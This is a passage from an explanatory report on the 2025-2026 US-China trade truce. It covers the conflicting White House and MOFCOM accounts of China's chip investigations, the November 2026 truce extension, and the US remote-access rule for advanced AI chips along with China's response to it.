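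MOFCOM's account contains no such promise. The nearest wording is that the two sides had reached consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises". That phrase could equally refer to the chip investigations or to other disputes involving companies, and it does not specify how China would handle the cases.

The US and Chinese governments released no joint text, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. The law firm called their accounts of the agreement "generally consistent". The accounts largely agree on tariffs and export controls, but not on the chip investigations.

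| Subject | White House | MOFCOM | What China is known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations of US chip companies | China will terminate them | No specific promise | Published no termination of the analog chip case |
| Shipping countermeasures | China will remove them | Suspension for one year | Suspended them for one year |
| Export controls of 9 October | China will suspend them | Suspension for one year | Suspended them for one year |
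| Lists of restricted US companies | China will suspend or remove its listings | No specific promise | Ended 25 listings and suspended 27 |

The two governments' accounts of the shipping dispute differed in a similar way. The White House said China would remove its measures, while MOFCOM said China would suspend them for one year, which it then did. The White House may also have overstated China's promise on chips by describing an agreement to pause the investigations as an agreement to terminate them.

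China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) reports that MOFCOM published notices between 7 and 10 November suspending tariffs, export controls and other measures. Geopolitechs' list of the non-tariff measures that China dropped includes the company listings and the optical fiber measure but no chip investigation. Trivium China's *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) had already asked by 4 November whether China was really dropping the antitrust cases.

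It is unclear whether the White House meant to include the anti-discrimination investigation, which targets the US government, not US companies. The investigation might instead fall under a separate promise in the fact sheet, that China would suspend or remove the retaliatory non-tariff measures it has taken since March 2025. China has not announced an end to the investigation under either promise.

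China may have refused to end the chip investigations and let the White House claim otherwise, or it may have privately agreed to stop work on them. A private agreement fits the later record better, because the analog chip case passed its September 2026 deadline with no known outcome.

If China did agree, it probably published nothing because it wanted to be able to resume the investigations if the truce failed. It is unlikely that China was embarrassed to let diplomacy, rather than evidence, decide a legal case, because MOFCOM openly gave diplomacy as the reason when it stopped enforcing the optical fiber measure.

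The United States kept a similar option by delaying its new tariff on Chinese chips until June 2027.

### The truce extension of November 2026

The main suspensions were due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended its side of the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. According to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), it kept these measures suspended:

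- A 24 percent tariff on US goods, though a separate 10 percent tariff stays in force
- Export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies
- Restrictions on 11 US companies on its unreliable entity list and 16 on its export control list
- Port fees on US-linked ships, and the shipping investigation
- Sanctions on five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean

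*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Washington extended its suspension of both the Affiliates Rule and its own shipping measures. Senior officials had held a video call three days earlier. None of the extension announcements mentioned the chip or trade barrier investigations.

The extension was meant to give negotiators more time. After the Washington summit in September, the two governments proposed reciprocal tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods, but they had not completed the deal by November. Alongside the extension, China's tariff commission noted that Washington intended to replace the tariffs that courts had struck down with new ones under Section 301, and warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).

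### The remote-access rule

A week later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department released new limits on remote access to advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that cannot import such a chip can rent time on one over the internet from a foreign data center. Controls on shipments to China do not prevent this, because the chip never enters the country.

The rule requires a US license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for certain US-headquartered buyers. The US government considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China.

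The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly explained the truce extension, so Treasury was involved in both the trade talks and the new controls.

China objected to the rule on 17 November. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked Washington to return to consultation. MOFCOM's statement, as Global Times reported it, gave no deadline and did not specify the countermeasures.

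The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

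Afterward, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal would test the truce. Others, cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year, while Xi had strengthened his position. Six days after the Shenzhen meeting, USTR issued its overcapacity findings.

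No Chinese countermeasure against the remote-access rule is known as of early December 2026. MOFCOM could prepare one without opening a new investigation, because its supply chain investigation already covers US limits on high-tech exports to China. It must complete, suspend or terminate that investigation by 27 December, two weeks before the truce extension expires. A finding against the United States would give China grounds for new tariffs just as the suspensions end. Suspending the investigation without any change in the US measures it covers would be strong evidence that the talks, rather than the law, are deciding the outcome.
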